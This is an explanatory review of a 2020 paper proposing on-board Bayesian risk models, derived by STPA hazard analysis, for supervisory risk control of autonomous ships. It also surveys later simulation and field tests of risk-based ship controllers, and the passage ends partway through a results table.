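# "Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships" (Utne, Rokseth, Sørensen and Vinnem, 2020)

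## The problem, the authors and the case for a risk model on board

An autonomous ship has a control system that does some or all of the crew's work. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Some still have people on the bridge, while others have no one on board and are monitored by a supervisor in a shore control centre who can intervene. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) proposed that the control system should include a risk model, update it with data during the voyage and use it to make decisions. They call this an online risk model, and they call risk management by the control system supervisory risk control.

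The paper appeared in April 2020 in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* (volume 196, article 106757). Its authors accurately describe their framework as "the first step towards supervisory risk control". They give a procedure for building the risk model, apply it to a collision example, and spend a few pages on how a controller might use the result. They leave the design of the controller to later work, some of which Johansen and Utne (2022) and others have since done.

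### Four authors and an industry project

All four authors worked at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, but in different fields. Ingrid Bouwer Utne is a risk analyst. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she served as an operations officer on two Norwegian navy frigates in the 1990s and took a doctorate in safety, reliability and maintenance in 2007. Børge Rokseth, her doctoral student until 2018 and then her postdoc, knew systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis on which the paper builds. In his thesis, *Safety and Verification of Advanced Maritime Vessels* (2018), he had already outlined a framework for risk models that follow a vessel's condition during operation. Asgeir J. Sørensen supplied the control engineering. He has been Professor of Marine Control Systems since 1999 and directed AMOS, the university's centre for autonomous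 marine operations, from 2013 to 2023, according to NTNU. Jan Erik Vinnem, who later wrote a book on online risk assessment with Parhizkar and Utne, had worked on offshore risk since the late 1970s.

Such a mix is less common than one might expect. In *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2024), Utne complained that designers and programmers often spend a long time on control systems and algorithms before anyone brings in a risk analysis. She attributed this to "a bit of a silo mentality".

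The idea developed over some years before the 2020 paper. *Risk management of autonomous marine systems and operations* (Utne, Sørensen and Schjølberg, 2017) classified the risks of such systems, and the 2020 paper uses its levels of autonomy. The four authors then presented a precursor, *Online Risk Modelling for Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Marine Systems* (Sørensen, Utne and colleagues, 2019), at the European Safety and Reliability Conference.

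Part of the paper's funding came from ORCAS ("Online risk management and risk control for autonomous ships"), a project that began in 2018 and that Utne managed. NTNU's *ORCAS* page lists two industrial partners: Kongsberg Maritime, which makes ship control systems, and DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships. Both helped finance the project, as did the Research Council of Norway. ORCAS paid for Rokseth's postdoc and three doctoral students.

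### Risk, autonomy and the layers of a control system

In a risk analysis, an analyst works out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. A risk model expresses the answers in words or numbers. Utne and colleagues consider only major accidents and leave out mishaps such as a fall on deck, which need much lighter assessment. A major accident may start on the ship, with a rudder failure or an engine-room fire, or outside it, with another vessel on a collision course.

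Analysts often draw an accident scenario as a bow tie, with the critical event at the knot, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. The framework covers only the causes, because the aim is to prevent the critical event. This is a sensible place to begin, but a model of the causes can estimate only how likely the ship is to get too close to something. Estimating how much harm would follow takes a separate calculation, and a controller that has to choose between two bad options would benefit from both estimates.

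The paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy. The descriptions and examples below come from slides by Utne (2017), *NTNU Centre for Autonomous Marine Operations and Systems*.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Marine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic operation (remote control) | A human directs all functions, some of them preprogrammed | Remotely operated underwater vehicle |
| 2 | Management by consent | The system recommends actions and prompts a human at important points | Underwater drone on an inspection, with a support vessel |
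| 3 | Semi-autonomous, or management by exception | The system acts where a human would be too slow; the human can override it | Energy management system |
| 4 | Highly autonomous | The system plans and replans in unstructured surroundings; a human may follow its progress | Underwater drone on a survey, without a support vessel |

A ship's level of autonomy can differ between functions on board and can change between departure, transit and docking. An operator can also return a highly autonomous ship to manual control. A ship is at level 4 if the operator gives only a destination and the guidance system plans the route, and at level 3 if the operator has to approve the plan.

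The control system has three layers. At the bottom, the execution layer drives the thrusters, rudders and other machinery. Above it, the guidance layer handles waypoints and sends reference commands to the controllers. The top layer, which the authors call the supervisory or mission layer, sets the objective of the voyage and plans how to reach it. Risk matters in all three layers, but the authors put the online risk model in the top one, where the system makes deliberate choices instead of reacting.

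To build the model they combine two established techniques. The first is STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control. An analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and the things they control, then asks how a hazard could arise if a controller gives a control action, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. STPA is useful for ships because their software can link parts that are otherwise separate. Designers may physically separate two engines so that one failure cannot stop both, but then control both with the same program. Methods that examine each component separately can miss that link. Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem (2018), in *Deriving Verification Objectives and Scenarios for Maritime Systems*, had similarly criticised the industry's checks on ships for focusing on single component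 failures and paying too little attention to how operators, computers and machinery interact.

The second technique is the Bayesian belief network, a graph in which each node represents a condition and each arrow shows that one condition influences another. Fog, for instance, might point to "late detection of an obstacle", which in turn points to "too close to an obstacle". Every node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When a sensor reports fog, Bayes' theorem is used to update the probabilities in the network, including that of being too close to an obstacle. A network can combine measurements with expert judgement, which is useful for ships with hardly any accident data.

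### From the design office to the voyage

The argument for carrying such a model on board begins with the observation that engineers do most risk analysis while designing a system and seldom use it to control risk once the system is running. This does little harm on a conventional ship, because the crew sees the weather worsening or the traffic increasing and slows down. Utne and colleagues write that at low levels of autonomy, awareness of the surroundings and of the ship's own condition depends mainly on human perception and fairly simple alarms.

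As autonomy rises, much of that awareness and decision-making moves from the operator to the control system. Utne et al. therefore distinguish two ways of controlling risk during a voyage. Either human operators and their organisation supervise the ship, or the control system does, which is called supervisory risk control. A ship may switch between the two depending on the situation and its level of autonomy. Utne et al. conclude that, because supervisory risk control prevails at high levels of autonomy, the system must be able to assess and control risk, and that it needs a risk model to do so.

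According to the Research Council of Norway's entry for ORCAS, it is neither economically viable nor acceptable from a risk perspective to shut down and restart a voyage because of hazards from the automation, including false alarms. Utne and colleagues likewise want risk control to act early enough that the ship does not have to fall back on its contingency systems.

They also looked for existing risk models they could use. An earlier review by Thieme, Utne and Haugen of 64 models of ship collision and grounding risk had found none directly suitable for autonomous ships. Other researchers had built models, some of them Bayesian networks, that update their risk estimates as new information arrives, but had not designed them for use by a ship's control system.

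On 8 November 2018 the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* hit the loaded tanker *Sola TS* in a fjord near Bergen. The tanker had radioed the frigate to ask it to change course, but the frigate's officer of the watch did not understand that the tanker was moving. Utne, who discussed the accident with Norwegian SciTech News, thinks better decision support could have made such a misunderstanding less likely, though she does not regard AI and autonomy as adequate safeguards by themselves. The accident shows that the human judgement autonomous ships would lose is fallible, but the task that went wrong here, interpreting information from the ship's instruments and radio, is also hard to automate.

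Utne and colleagues list four things that supervisory risk control requires:

1. Designers must know which hazardous events to prevent and what causes them.
2. The system must be able to observe those causes, and verify that they are present, during operation.
3. Designers must know which combinations of causes can lead to a hazardous event, and must structure them so that the system can gather and assess information about them in real time.
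4. The system must determine how different combinations affect the overall level of risk, so that it, or a human operator at low levels of autonomy, gets an early warning.

The paper concentrates on the first and third requirements. STPA identifies the hazards and their causes, and the structure of the network shows how the causes combine. The second requirement depends on sensors and the fourth on probabilities. Without them, an engineer could use the network to see what to watch for, but a ship could not use it to steer.

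### Two neighbours: fault-tolerant control and dynamic positioning

Control engineers already have fault-tolerant control to keep a damaged system working. It detects and diagnoses internal faults, mainly in the execution layer, and limits their effects. If a thruster fails, for example, the system can spread the load over the others. Utne and colleagues say that supervisory risk control goes further because it can learn, adapt and improve. This is an odd distinction, since their own framework does little of this. The network revises its estimates as data arrive, but analysts decide beforehand what is in it. A clearer difference is that a ship can be in danger even when every component works. A fault detector would not detect the danger if the ship were going too fast through a crowded strait in poor visibility.

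Dynamic positioning systems, which use thrusters to hold a vessel in place, for instance beside an oil platform, come closer to online risk modelling. Commercial versions include an online consequence analysis, which calculates during operation whether the vessel could still keep its position after any single failure in its thruster or power systems, and warns the operator if it could not. The authors call this an existing "premature" example of online risk modelling.

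They describe the calculation this way because it assumes static conditions and includes no risk assessment or risk model. It tests whether the vessel would survive a failure but doesn't estimate how likely the failure is. It also covers only thrusters and power, although problems with its radar or cameras can endanger an autonomous ship just as easily. The authors suggest extending the analysis to navigation, acoustic, radar and visual sensors and combining it with risk models, so that the system could, among other things, select a suitable level of autonomy for the conditions.

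### Does the ship need a risk model, or only some way of handling risk?

The weak step in the argument is the last one, that the control system needs an explicit risk model with named causes and probabilities. If the system takes over judgement from the crew, it must handle risk somehow, but it could do so without such a model. Designers could forbid the ship to sail in certain weather, set a generous minimum distance to other vessels, or write a penalty for close approaches into a collision-avoidance algorithm. Utne and colleagues themselves mention a 2016 method by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro that avoids collisions by simulating ahead and assessing the predicted hazard. They object that nobody had analysed the risk systematically or included it as a risk model. That may be a shortcoming, but only a comparison could show that it makes a ship less safe.

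They also write that their collision example demonstrates the need for online risk models. They support this by saying that an error in the guidance system can lead to a hazardous manoeuvre, and that a model warning of high uncertainty about the ship's own position "could be useful". It could be, but navigation filters commonly estimate their own error, and a simple rule to slow down when that estimate grows too large would serve the same purpose.

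The third requirement gives them a better argument than either of these, because causes combine. Moderate traffic, light fog and a radar working slightly below its best might each fall within its own limit, so a controller with separate limits would carry on at full speed, even though the three together leave too little time to detect a small boat. A network can represent this combined effect. It can also bring different kinds of danger into one estimate, which the controller can then weigh against fuel and delay. Utne noted in 2024 that people who work on control and AI typically use the distance between vessels as a risk factor, although ships also run aground, catch fire, capsize and sink. An explicit model is therefore attractive, provided that its probabilities are roughly right. A crude safety margin may do better than a model whose probabilities are badly wrong.

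Utne's group argues for on-board risk models more strongly in some papers than in others, and the weaker wording fits the reasoning better. *Online risk modeling of autonomous marine systems* (Yang, Bremnes and Utne, 2023) calls an online risk model "necessary" where few or no operators take part. *Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making* (Thieme, Rokseth and Utne, 2023) says only that information about risk "may improve" decisions, and *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) calls it "desirable" that highly autonomous systems use risk models.

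The premise that judgement passes to the machine also needs qualifying. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne (2023), in *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, accept that autonomous ships still need human supervisors, for instance in remote control centres. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* adds that operators who step in less often are likely to face harder and more urgent decisions when they do. The 2020 framework can accommodate human supervision, since its early warnings may go to a person as well as to the controller. However, a warning that suits an algorithm may be of little use to a supervisor who has only a minute to decide.

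Describing a later project, BREACH, in CORDIS's *A human-like perception system for marine applications*, Utne mentions only "a few preliminary concepts" that couple risk models with control algorithms and AI, and no fundamental framework for risk-based control. In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) still finds it challenging to measure risk in a way that reflects safe operation and that a control system can use, for example to plan a path.

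## The desk analysis: from a list of hazards to a risk network

Utne and colleagues try out their method on an uncrewed ship that sails a pre-planned route while a supervisor watches from a shore control centre. The route is a set of waypoints with arrival times, and the ship may leave it to avoid an obstacle, shallow water or bad weather. An analyst first uses STPA to find out how the control system could cause an accident (steps S1 to S4), then turns those findings into a Bayesian network (steps B1 to B5).

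### From the control structure to seven scenarios

Step S1 describes the ship as a hierarchy of controllers. At the top, the supervisor on shore plans the voyage and can change the route or order a fallback, such as circling the nearest waypoint. The levels below are the guidance system, which adapts the path to incoming data, and the execution layer. A sensor system measures the ship's position and motion, and must also detect, track and classify obstacles.

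The guidance system has several responsibilities, including configuring the power and sensor systems. For lack of space, the authors analyze only one, updating the planned path from real-time data. They brainstormed what information the guidance system needs to do this and identified eight "process variables". Five concern obstacles: their intentions, signals, type, current position and motion, and whether any are on the planned path or soon will be. The other three are the ship's own position and motion, its planned path, and the minimum safe distance.

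In step S2, the accident is a collision between the ship and an obstacle, and the hazard that precedes it is the ship not keeping a safe distance. The safety constraint is therefore that the ship must keep an area around itself, the ship safety domain, free of obstacles. A ship can violate this constraint and still miss the obstacle, so the probability of the hazard is higher than the probability of a collision.

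In step S3 the analyst asks how a path update could violate the constraint. Of the standard STPA questions, the one about duration drops out, because an update happens at a single moment. The rest yield four unsafe control actions:

1. The guidance system issues an update that would bring an obstacle inside the safety domain.
2. It issues a safe update, but the ship does not follow it and comes too close to an obstacle.
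3. It issues no update although the ship needs one to stay clear.
4. It issues the necessary update too late.

Utne and colleagues develop only the first of these. They note that STPA has no settled way of ranking control actions by importance, so the analyst has to decide which ones deserve more work.

Step S4 identifies the circumstances in which the guidance system would issue such a bad update. Utne et al. searched the control structure and the process variables for ways a normal situation could become hazardous, and they present a selection of seven scenarios with their causes. Four scenarios are failures of the sensor system, one for each of its four jobs. In the other three, an obstacle behaves unexpectedly, no safe path exists, or the new path turns too sharply for the ship to follow.

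### From scenarios to nodes

The second phase turns the STPA results into a risk network that keeps their hierarchy. In step B1, the hazard becomes the end node and the unsafe control action becomes the node below it. In step B2, each scenario becomes a high-level risk influencing factor, and in step B3, the causes of each scenario become input nodes. Some causes recur across scenarios, so one input can affect several factors. Traffic density, for instance, affects the prediction of intentions, the detection of obstacles and the number of safe paths available. Once duplicates are removed, the network has 26 nodes: 17 inputs, seven high-level factors, the unsafe control action and the hazard.

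The table shows how the seven scenarios map onto the network. The last column gives the product of the numbers of states that Utne and colleagues suggest for the inputs in each row.

| Scenario | High-level factor | Inputs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle behaves unexpectedly | Prediction of obstacle's intention | Obstacle type, traffic density, type of traffic situation, obstacle's signalling, its technical condition, its manoeuvrability | 972 |
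| The ship's own position or motion is wrong or imprecise | Measurement of own position and motion | Reliability of that measurement, weather | 15 |
| The estimate of an obstacle's position or motion is wrong | Estimation of obstacle's position and motion | Weather, visibility, reliability of tracking | 45 |
| The system assigns an obstacle to the wrong type | Obstacle classification | Visibility, reliability of classification, obstacle type | 54 |
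| While avoiding some obstacles, the ship misses another | Obstacle detection time | Reliability of detection, traffic density, own speed, obstacle's speed | 81 |
| Every available path violates the safety domain | Feasible navigational options | Traffic density, narrowness of the safe area, own manoeuvrability, weather | 90 |
| The new path turns too sharply for the ship | Trajectory-following performance | Own speed, weather, minimum turn radius, own manoeuvrability | 60 |

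In the paper's example of a misclassified obstacle, the system takes an iceberg for a cargo ship. The causes are poor visibility, an unreliable classification function and the type of obstacle, since some types are harder to recognise than others. These three become inputs to a factor called "obstacle classification", which has the states correct, wrong and no diagnosis. This factor points to the prediction of the obstacle's intention, and only that prediction points to the unsafe action, which points to the hazard.

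In the risk network, misclassifying an obstacle leads to harm through a wrong forecast of where the obstacle will go. If the guidance system mistakes an iceberg for a cargo ship, which may give way, it can plan a path that is safe only if the obstacle turns. The iceberg does not turn, so the path leads into the safety domain. Errors in estimating an obstacle's position and motion follow the same route through the network because they also make the forecast wrong.

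That arrangement is a judgement that an analyst could reasonably dispute. The process variables listed for the iceberg scenario include the minimum safe distance. If the ship keeps farther from ice than from cargo ships, mistaking an iceberg for a cargo ship would also make the safety domain too small, and the update could be unsafe even with a perfect forecast of the iceberg's drift. The network would then need a second arrow, directly from classification to the unsafe action. STPA supplies the levels of the network and a first set of arrows, but the analyst must still consider how the scenarios affect one another, as Utne et al. advise.

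Modelling only one unsafe action also leaves a large gap. If the ship fails to detect the only boat in its way and holds its course, it has issued no update, so the failure belongs to the third unsafe action, which has no network. The detection factor in the example covers only the case in which the ship is already steering around something else. None of the 17 inputs describes the supervisor on shore or the radio link, although the authors say the shore control centre would help classify obstacles.

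### Thousands of probabilities

STPA gives no numbers. In step B4, the analyst therefore has to define the states of every node and fill in the conditional probability tables, which is laborious. The prediction of an obstacle's intention has six listed inputs. Obstacle type has six states, signalling has two and the other four have three each, which gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 972 combinations. Two more factors, one for classification and one for the obstacle's position and motion, also point to this node. They have three states each, which raises the number to 8,748. For each combination, someone has to estimate how likely the prediction is to be correct, imprecise or incorrect. Since the three probabilities add up to one, each combination needs two independent numbers, or 17,496 for this node alone.

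According to the paper, an obstacle's technical condition affects its manoeuvrability. If technical condition affects the prediction only through manoeuvrability, the analyst can delete its direct arrow to the prediction node and cut the table to a third of its size, or 2,916 combinations. That is still far more than an expert can judge one by one, and no accident record for autonomous ships could fill the table.

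Utne and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations grow exponentially and that this step "can be quite demanding". They refer to the standard methods for quantifying such networks but leave the quantification out of the paper. One of these methods, ranked nodes, uses a formula to generate the whole table from a weight for each parent and a variance. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues used it for a later ship network in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), but did not calibrate that network to accident data. The method suits states that run from low to high, so obstacle type, which has no such order, would need separate treatment.

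The suggested states also need work. A single weather node with the states good, storm, rain, windy and fog cannot represent a day that is both windy and rainy. The obstacle types include cargo ships, fishing vessels and yachts, but the iceberg in the authors' scenario would have to count as "stationary", even though it drifts. The authors say the states require further validation once someone collects data for the tables.

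In step B5, the analyst connects the network to the ship by deciding which inputs the sensors can measure during the voyage, which must come from historical data or expert judgement, and how often to update each. Traffic density needs frequent updates. The authors describe two extremes for the reliability of the ship's own position. The simple version uses a fixed value based on the quality of the equipment. The refined version monitors each sensor's noise and erratic readings and registers events such as the loss of a satellite signal. A fixed value takes much less work, but the risk estimate would then stay the same when the satellite signal disappeared, which is when an update matters most.

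### Two ways to steer by the network

With its tables filled, the network could give the probability of the hazard for any set of observations. A controller must also choose which action to take, and Utne and colleagues sketch two designs for this.

In the feedback design, the network estimates the current risk using data from the actual voyage. The controller uses a model to predict how its actions would change that risk, then chooses the action with the lowest total cost, counting both the risk and the cost of reducing it, such as extra fuel or delay. The calculation includes the cost of reducing risk because every voyage carries some risk, and minimizing risk alone would keep the ship in port.

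A small example shows the arithmetic. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the ship's detection of obstacles is poor 10% of the time. The probability of the unsafe action is 0.20 when detection is poor and 0.01 when it is good. Before the ship has any information about its detection, the overall probability is

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029.

Once the system establishes that detection is poor, the probability of an unsafe action rises to 0.20. In this example, each unsafe action leads to the hazard and a loss of 1,000, while slowing down causes a loss of 50 through delay. Slowing down reduces the probability of an unsafe action from 0.20 to 0.08 when detection is poor, and from 0.01 to 0.004 when it is good.

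| What the controller knows | Expected cost at full speed | Expected cost when slowing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection is poor | 200 | 80 + 50 = 130 | Slow down |
| Detection is good | 10 | 4 + 50 = 54 | Keep speed |
| Nothing about detection | 29 | 11.6 + 50 = 61.6 | Keep speed |

Slowing down lowers the expected cost only when detection is poor, and a controller that relied on the average would never slow down. This is the reason to update the model during the voyage. If the controller always has accurate information about the state of its detection, its expected cost is 0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 10 = 22, compared with 29 if it never does.

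A ship can seldom observe poor detection directly, because it has no count of the boats it has missed. It has to infer the problem from fog, heavy traffic or a noisy radar. With the same numbers, slowing becomes worthwhile when the probability of poor detection passes about 39%. The decision also depends heavily on the expert's figures. If the expert had written 0.07 instead of 0.20, and slowing still removed three-fifths of the risk, full speed would cost 70 and slowing 78, so the ship would stay at full speed in the fog. Halving the cost of the hazard has a milder effect. When detection is poor, slowing is still the better choice, at a cost of 90 compared with 100 for full speed.

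The predictive design simulates the next part of the voyage from the ship's present state, using a mathematical model of the ship and its surroundings (a digital twin). The risk network takes its inputs from this simulation, and the controller searches for the sequence of future actions with the lowest cost. Engineers call this model predictive control, and industry has used it widely for other purposes. Typically, the controller carries out the first part of the best plan, then repeats the calculation with fresh data.

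Simulating future risk helps, for example, when a ship in open water will reach a narrow, crowded strait in ten minutes. The present risk is low and gives no reason to slow down. A simulation that includes the strait shows the risk rising early enough for the ship to slow down easily. But the simulation must also forecast what other vessels will do, and its accuracy is limited by that forecast. In the paper's example, the forecast has the largest probability table and some of the least certain inputs. The controller must also run the network many times for each decision, so a detailed network may be too slow. Utne and colleagues call choosing the parameters and objectives for such a controller "a very challenging computational task", and they do not attempt it.

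### How much risk may the ship take right now?

Both designs require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, either by setting a limit or by setting how much risk counts against other goals. Existing criteria are of little help. The paper cites guidelines from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. For new ships, they propose limiting the annual risk of death to 1 in 10,000 for crew and 1 in 100,000 for passengers and third parties. Utne and colleagues say that such figures do not give meaningful information about the level of risk during operation.

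Part of the difficulty is that a yearly limit covers all the risks to a person on board, including fires and storms. To use it in one encounter with one fishing boat, an engineer would have to divide it up. If a ship had 2,000 encounters a year and the whole allowance went to collisions, an even split would leave each crew member a 1 in 20 million chance of death per encounter. But an even split makes no sense, because entering a harbour is unavoidably more dangerous than crossing open water. Nor would a quiet year justify recklessness in December. The engineer would also need to know how often a violation of the safety domain ends in a collision and how often a collision kills someone, neither of which the network covers. The ship in the example also has no crew, so the people at risk are mostly on other vessels, and many of them will meet it only once.

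The paper also considers other measures. The offshore oil and gas industry uses "loss of main safety functions", which for a ship might mean losing hull integrity or the collision-avoidance system. These failures occur earlier in the chain of events than deaths, so estimates of them are less uncertain. Safety integrity levels, a standard way of grading safety equipment, limit how often a device may fail when it is needed. They are useful to someone buying the equipment, but they do not describe how dangerous the ship's situation is.

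DNV, then called DNV GL, suggested in 2018 that autonomous ships should be as safe as conventional ships of the same type. This is now the international aim. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announces a code for autonomous cargo ships, voluntary since 1 July 2026, that calls for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and strongly emphasises risk assessment. The standard is sensible for approving a ship, but whoever programs the controller still has to turn it into a limit for a particular moment. Gezer and colleagues openly treat their limit as a design parameter, which leaves the designer to decide what is acceptable.

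Utne and colleagues propose starting from the safety constraints that STPA produces. The constraint "Keep the safety domain free of obstacles" refers to something a ship can check while sailing, but it does not yet specify how large the domain should be or what probability of violating it would justify a detour. Utne and colleagues accept that both the constraints and the acceptance criteria still need numbers.

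### A structure without numbers

The case study supports the paper's main methodological claim. It starts from a description of the control system and produces a network in which every node has a stated justification. This is better than asking experts to draw a network from scratch, because a reviewer can trace an arrow back to a scenario and challenge it, as with the iceberg. Another advantage is that the method does not need accident reports. However, Utne and colleagues applied it only once, to their own example, so the case study does not show whether another team would derive a similar network from the same ship.

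The analysis gives no evidence on safety, because the network has no probabilities. Utne et al. performed no validation and no sensitivity analysis, which would have shown which inputs matter most; they explain that their purpose was to demonstrate the link between STPA and the network. They also leave open how to merge the networks for several unsafe actions. Weather, traffic and speed would appear in most of these networks, so a careless merger could count the same hazard, such as fog, several times.

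## Tests of risk-based controllers in simulation and at sea

The network that Utne and colleagues published in 2020 had no probabilities, so a ship could not use it to steer. Over the next six years, researchers at NTNU and their partners built quantitative risk models, connected them to controllers and tested them, mostly in simulation. NTNU lists Thomas Johansen, Tobias Torben and Simon Blindheim as the doctoral students on ORCAS, and at least one of them is an author of every test described here up to 2023. Utne co-wrote all the studies below except one, which her former postdoc Rokseth co-wrote. The people who proposed the idea have therefore also tested it, which is normal at this stage but is a reason for some caution when they call a result promising.

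### Choosing an engine, a control mode and a speed

*Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) combined STPA and a Bayesian network, as the 2020 paper had proposed, and passed the resulting risk estimate to a supervisory risk controller that weighs risk against operating cost. In the case study, the controller could change the active machinery, the control mode and the speed while the ship followed a route in changing conditions. Johansen and Utne report that it chose the optimum combination, but the optimum depends on how risk and cost are calculated in the controller. The test therefore shows that a controller can turn a changing risk estimate into commands, but it can't show that the estimate is right.

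In *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023), Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen treat the choice of engine as a safety decision because each machinery arrangement fails and recovers differently. A ship can run aground under power because of a navigational error, or it can lose power and drift aground. Whether a ship without power drifts aground depends on the wind, the distance to land and how quickly an engine restarts. Their simulated ship, an 81.5-metre coastal freighter, has one propeller, a main engine and two smaller diesel generators. The main engine can drive the propeller and supply the ship's electricity, or a generator can supply the electricity instead. The generators can also drive the propeller through an electric motor.

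The risk model assumes that a component fails at a constant rate λ, so the probability of a failure during a time Δt is 1 − e^(−λΔt). A simulator then estimates how long the ship would take to drift to land without power. The model compares this with the time needed to restore power and multiplies the probability of grounding by the cost of a grounding. As an invented example, suppose a ship loses power once in 1,000 hours on average and spends half an hour upwind of a reef. The chance of losing power there is about 0.0005. If there is a 20% chance that no engine starts in time, and a grounding costs €20 million, the expected loss is €2,000. Halving the chance of losing power would then justify spending up to €1,000 on extra fuel.

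In an earlier study, Rokseth and Utne let a controller choose only the machinery arrangement, which had a limited effect on grounding risk and fuel consumption. Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen therefore let the planner move the waypoints as well. They tested it in a simulated area near Ålesund where the planned route crossed an island and the ship could pass on either side. Judged by eye, the new paths were more efficient than those of their earlier planners and closer to how a human navigator would pass the islands.

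### Risk costs without a risk network

In *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, Blindheim, Johansen and Utne also started from STPA, but they turned its findings directly into a cost function without using a Bayesian network. Their controller therefore handles risk without an explicit risk model.

The hazard analysis yields safety constraints, such as keeping a minimum distance from land. Each constraint becomes a penalty of the form μe^(−ζs), where s is the distance the ship has to spare, μ sets the penalty's size and ζ its steepness. The penalty is negligible far from land and rises steeply near it. Blindheim et al. defined penalties for the minimum distance, for an extra margin in case the engine fails, and for wind that blows the ship towards land. To get starting weights, they scored each constraint from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection,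 and multiplied the scores. The minimum distance got 9 × 4 × 3 = 108, the extra margin 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 and the wind 9 × 6 × 4 = 216. They then tuned the weights in repeated simulations, so the final values may depend little on these scores.

A simulation study tested the controller on nine square kilometres of water south of the island of Giske and compared it with the same controller without the risk costs. The controller planned 20 minutes ahead in 30-second steps. With the risk costs, the ship kept farther from the islands. Twenty successive plans took at most 12.4 seconds on a desktop computer, so computing time was no obstacle. The study also gives a reason not to rely on a wide fixed safety margin. Widening the margin around the islands from 50 to 200 metres left the ship little room in the strait, and 400 metres would have closed it.

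The hazard analysis affects the ship's behaviour less directly than the method suggests. If an extra margin m applies, the cost becomes μe^(−ζ(s−m)), which equals μe^(ζm) × e^(−ζs), so the extra margin only makes the original cost larger. Blindheim et al. acknowledge that they could have obtained the same path by adjusting the first cost. The wind cost appears to be wrong as printed. It multiplies the distance to land by the onshore wind speed, so a stronger onshore wind increases the calculated margin and lowers the cost. Dividing by the wind speed would have the intended effect. The program may be correct, but Blindheim et al. checked the results mainly by inspecting the paths, which might not reveal such a mistake. They also left out other vessels, waves and currents.

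### Sailing like the crew

In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) derived a Bayesian network from STPA, supplied it with electronic chart data and used it in a supervisory risk controller. They compared the controller's behaviour with data from an existing crewed ship on two coastal routes and found that the two were similar in speed and manoeuvring.

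They also used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to check the controller against safety and performance requirements. Temporal logic expresses a requirement such as "always stay at least 100 metres from land" as a formula that a program can test on a simulated voyage. The result can include how narrowly the ship passed. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can use these results to predict how the controller would perform in conditions that haven't been simulated, and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. This tests the controller more rigorously than looking at a few paths, but it covers only the requirements someone wrote down, and its results are only as reliable as the simulator.

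The comparison with the crew is a useful check, because a controller that sped through narrow passages or stopped in open water would have failed it. But it does not measure accident risk. Crews seldom have accidents, so we can learn almost nothing from two routes about how often a ship would have one. After n voyages without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3 in n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 voyages would take about 30,000 voyages without an accident.

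The same speed can also be safe for one ship and dangerous for another. A crew may take a strait at 12 knots because the lookout will see a kayak in time. A controller with a poorer camera runs a greater risk on the same track at the same speed, yet it would get a perfect score in the comparison. A controller that sailed more slowly than the crew would score worse, even if the crew had been going too fast.

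### Three measures of risk in the Trondheimsfjord

A controller that minimises risk needs a numerical measure of risk. Kristensen and colleagues at NTNU, the research institute SINTEF Ocean and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied how much the choice of measure matters. Their test case was a small uncrewed surface vehicle that follows an underwater drone. They planned its path using three risk metrics: expected economic loss, individual risk (the chance that a given person dies) and the probability of a hazardous event. In simulations and then field trials in the Trondheimsfjord, they found that each metric influenced the planned path.

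An invented example shows how this can happen. A vehicle has three possible routes, and the economic loss includes only damage to the vehicle.

| Route | Probability of a hazardous event | Expected economic loss | Chance of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a rocky shore | 2% | €1,000 | 0 |
| Among kayaks | 1% | €50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Across a shipping lane | 0.2% | €400 | 1 in 50,000 |

Three controllers that work correctly and use the same facts steer the ship along different routes. The one that minimises the probability of a hazardous event crosses the shipping lane. The one that minimises economic loss takes the ship among the kayaks, where a collision would do the ship little damage, and the one that minimises the chance of a death takes it along the rocks.

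The choice of metric matters for the 2020 framework because its network ends at the hazard and can give only the probability of a hazardous event. That probability does not distinguish a light scrape from a fatal collision. The field trial by Kristensen and colleagues is also the only test in this group that used risk-based planning on a real vehicle at sea. It shows that the choice of metric has practical effects, but it does not show which of the three metrics is safest, because that would require a separate measure of safety. The trial used a small survey vehicle, which is very different from a cargo ship.

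### A risk network inside the path planner

Two planners from 2026 use a Bayesian network while searching for a path. Both search with RRT*, a method that picks random points in the water, adds them to a growing tree of possible paths, and reconnects a branch when it finds a better way to reach a point.

Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, gave each path the cost

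J = αD + (1 − α)βB

where D is the length of the path, B is the hazard probability accumulated along it, and β puts the two on a comparable scale. With α = 1 the planner looks only for the shortest path, and with α = 0 only for the least hazardous one. They simulated 50 trials for each of five values of α, with both fixed and moving obstacles.

| α | Mean path length | Mean hazard probability | Highest hazard probability |
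|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
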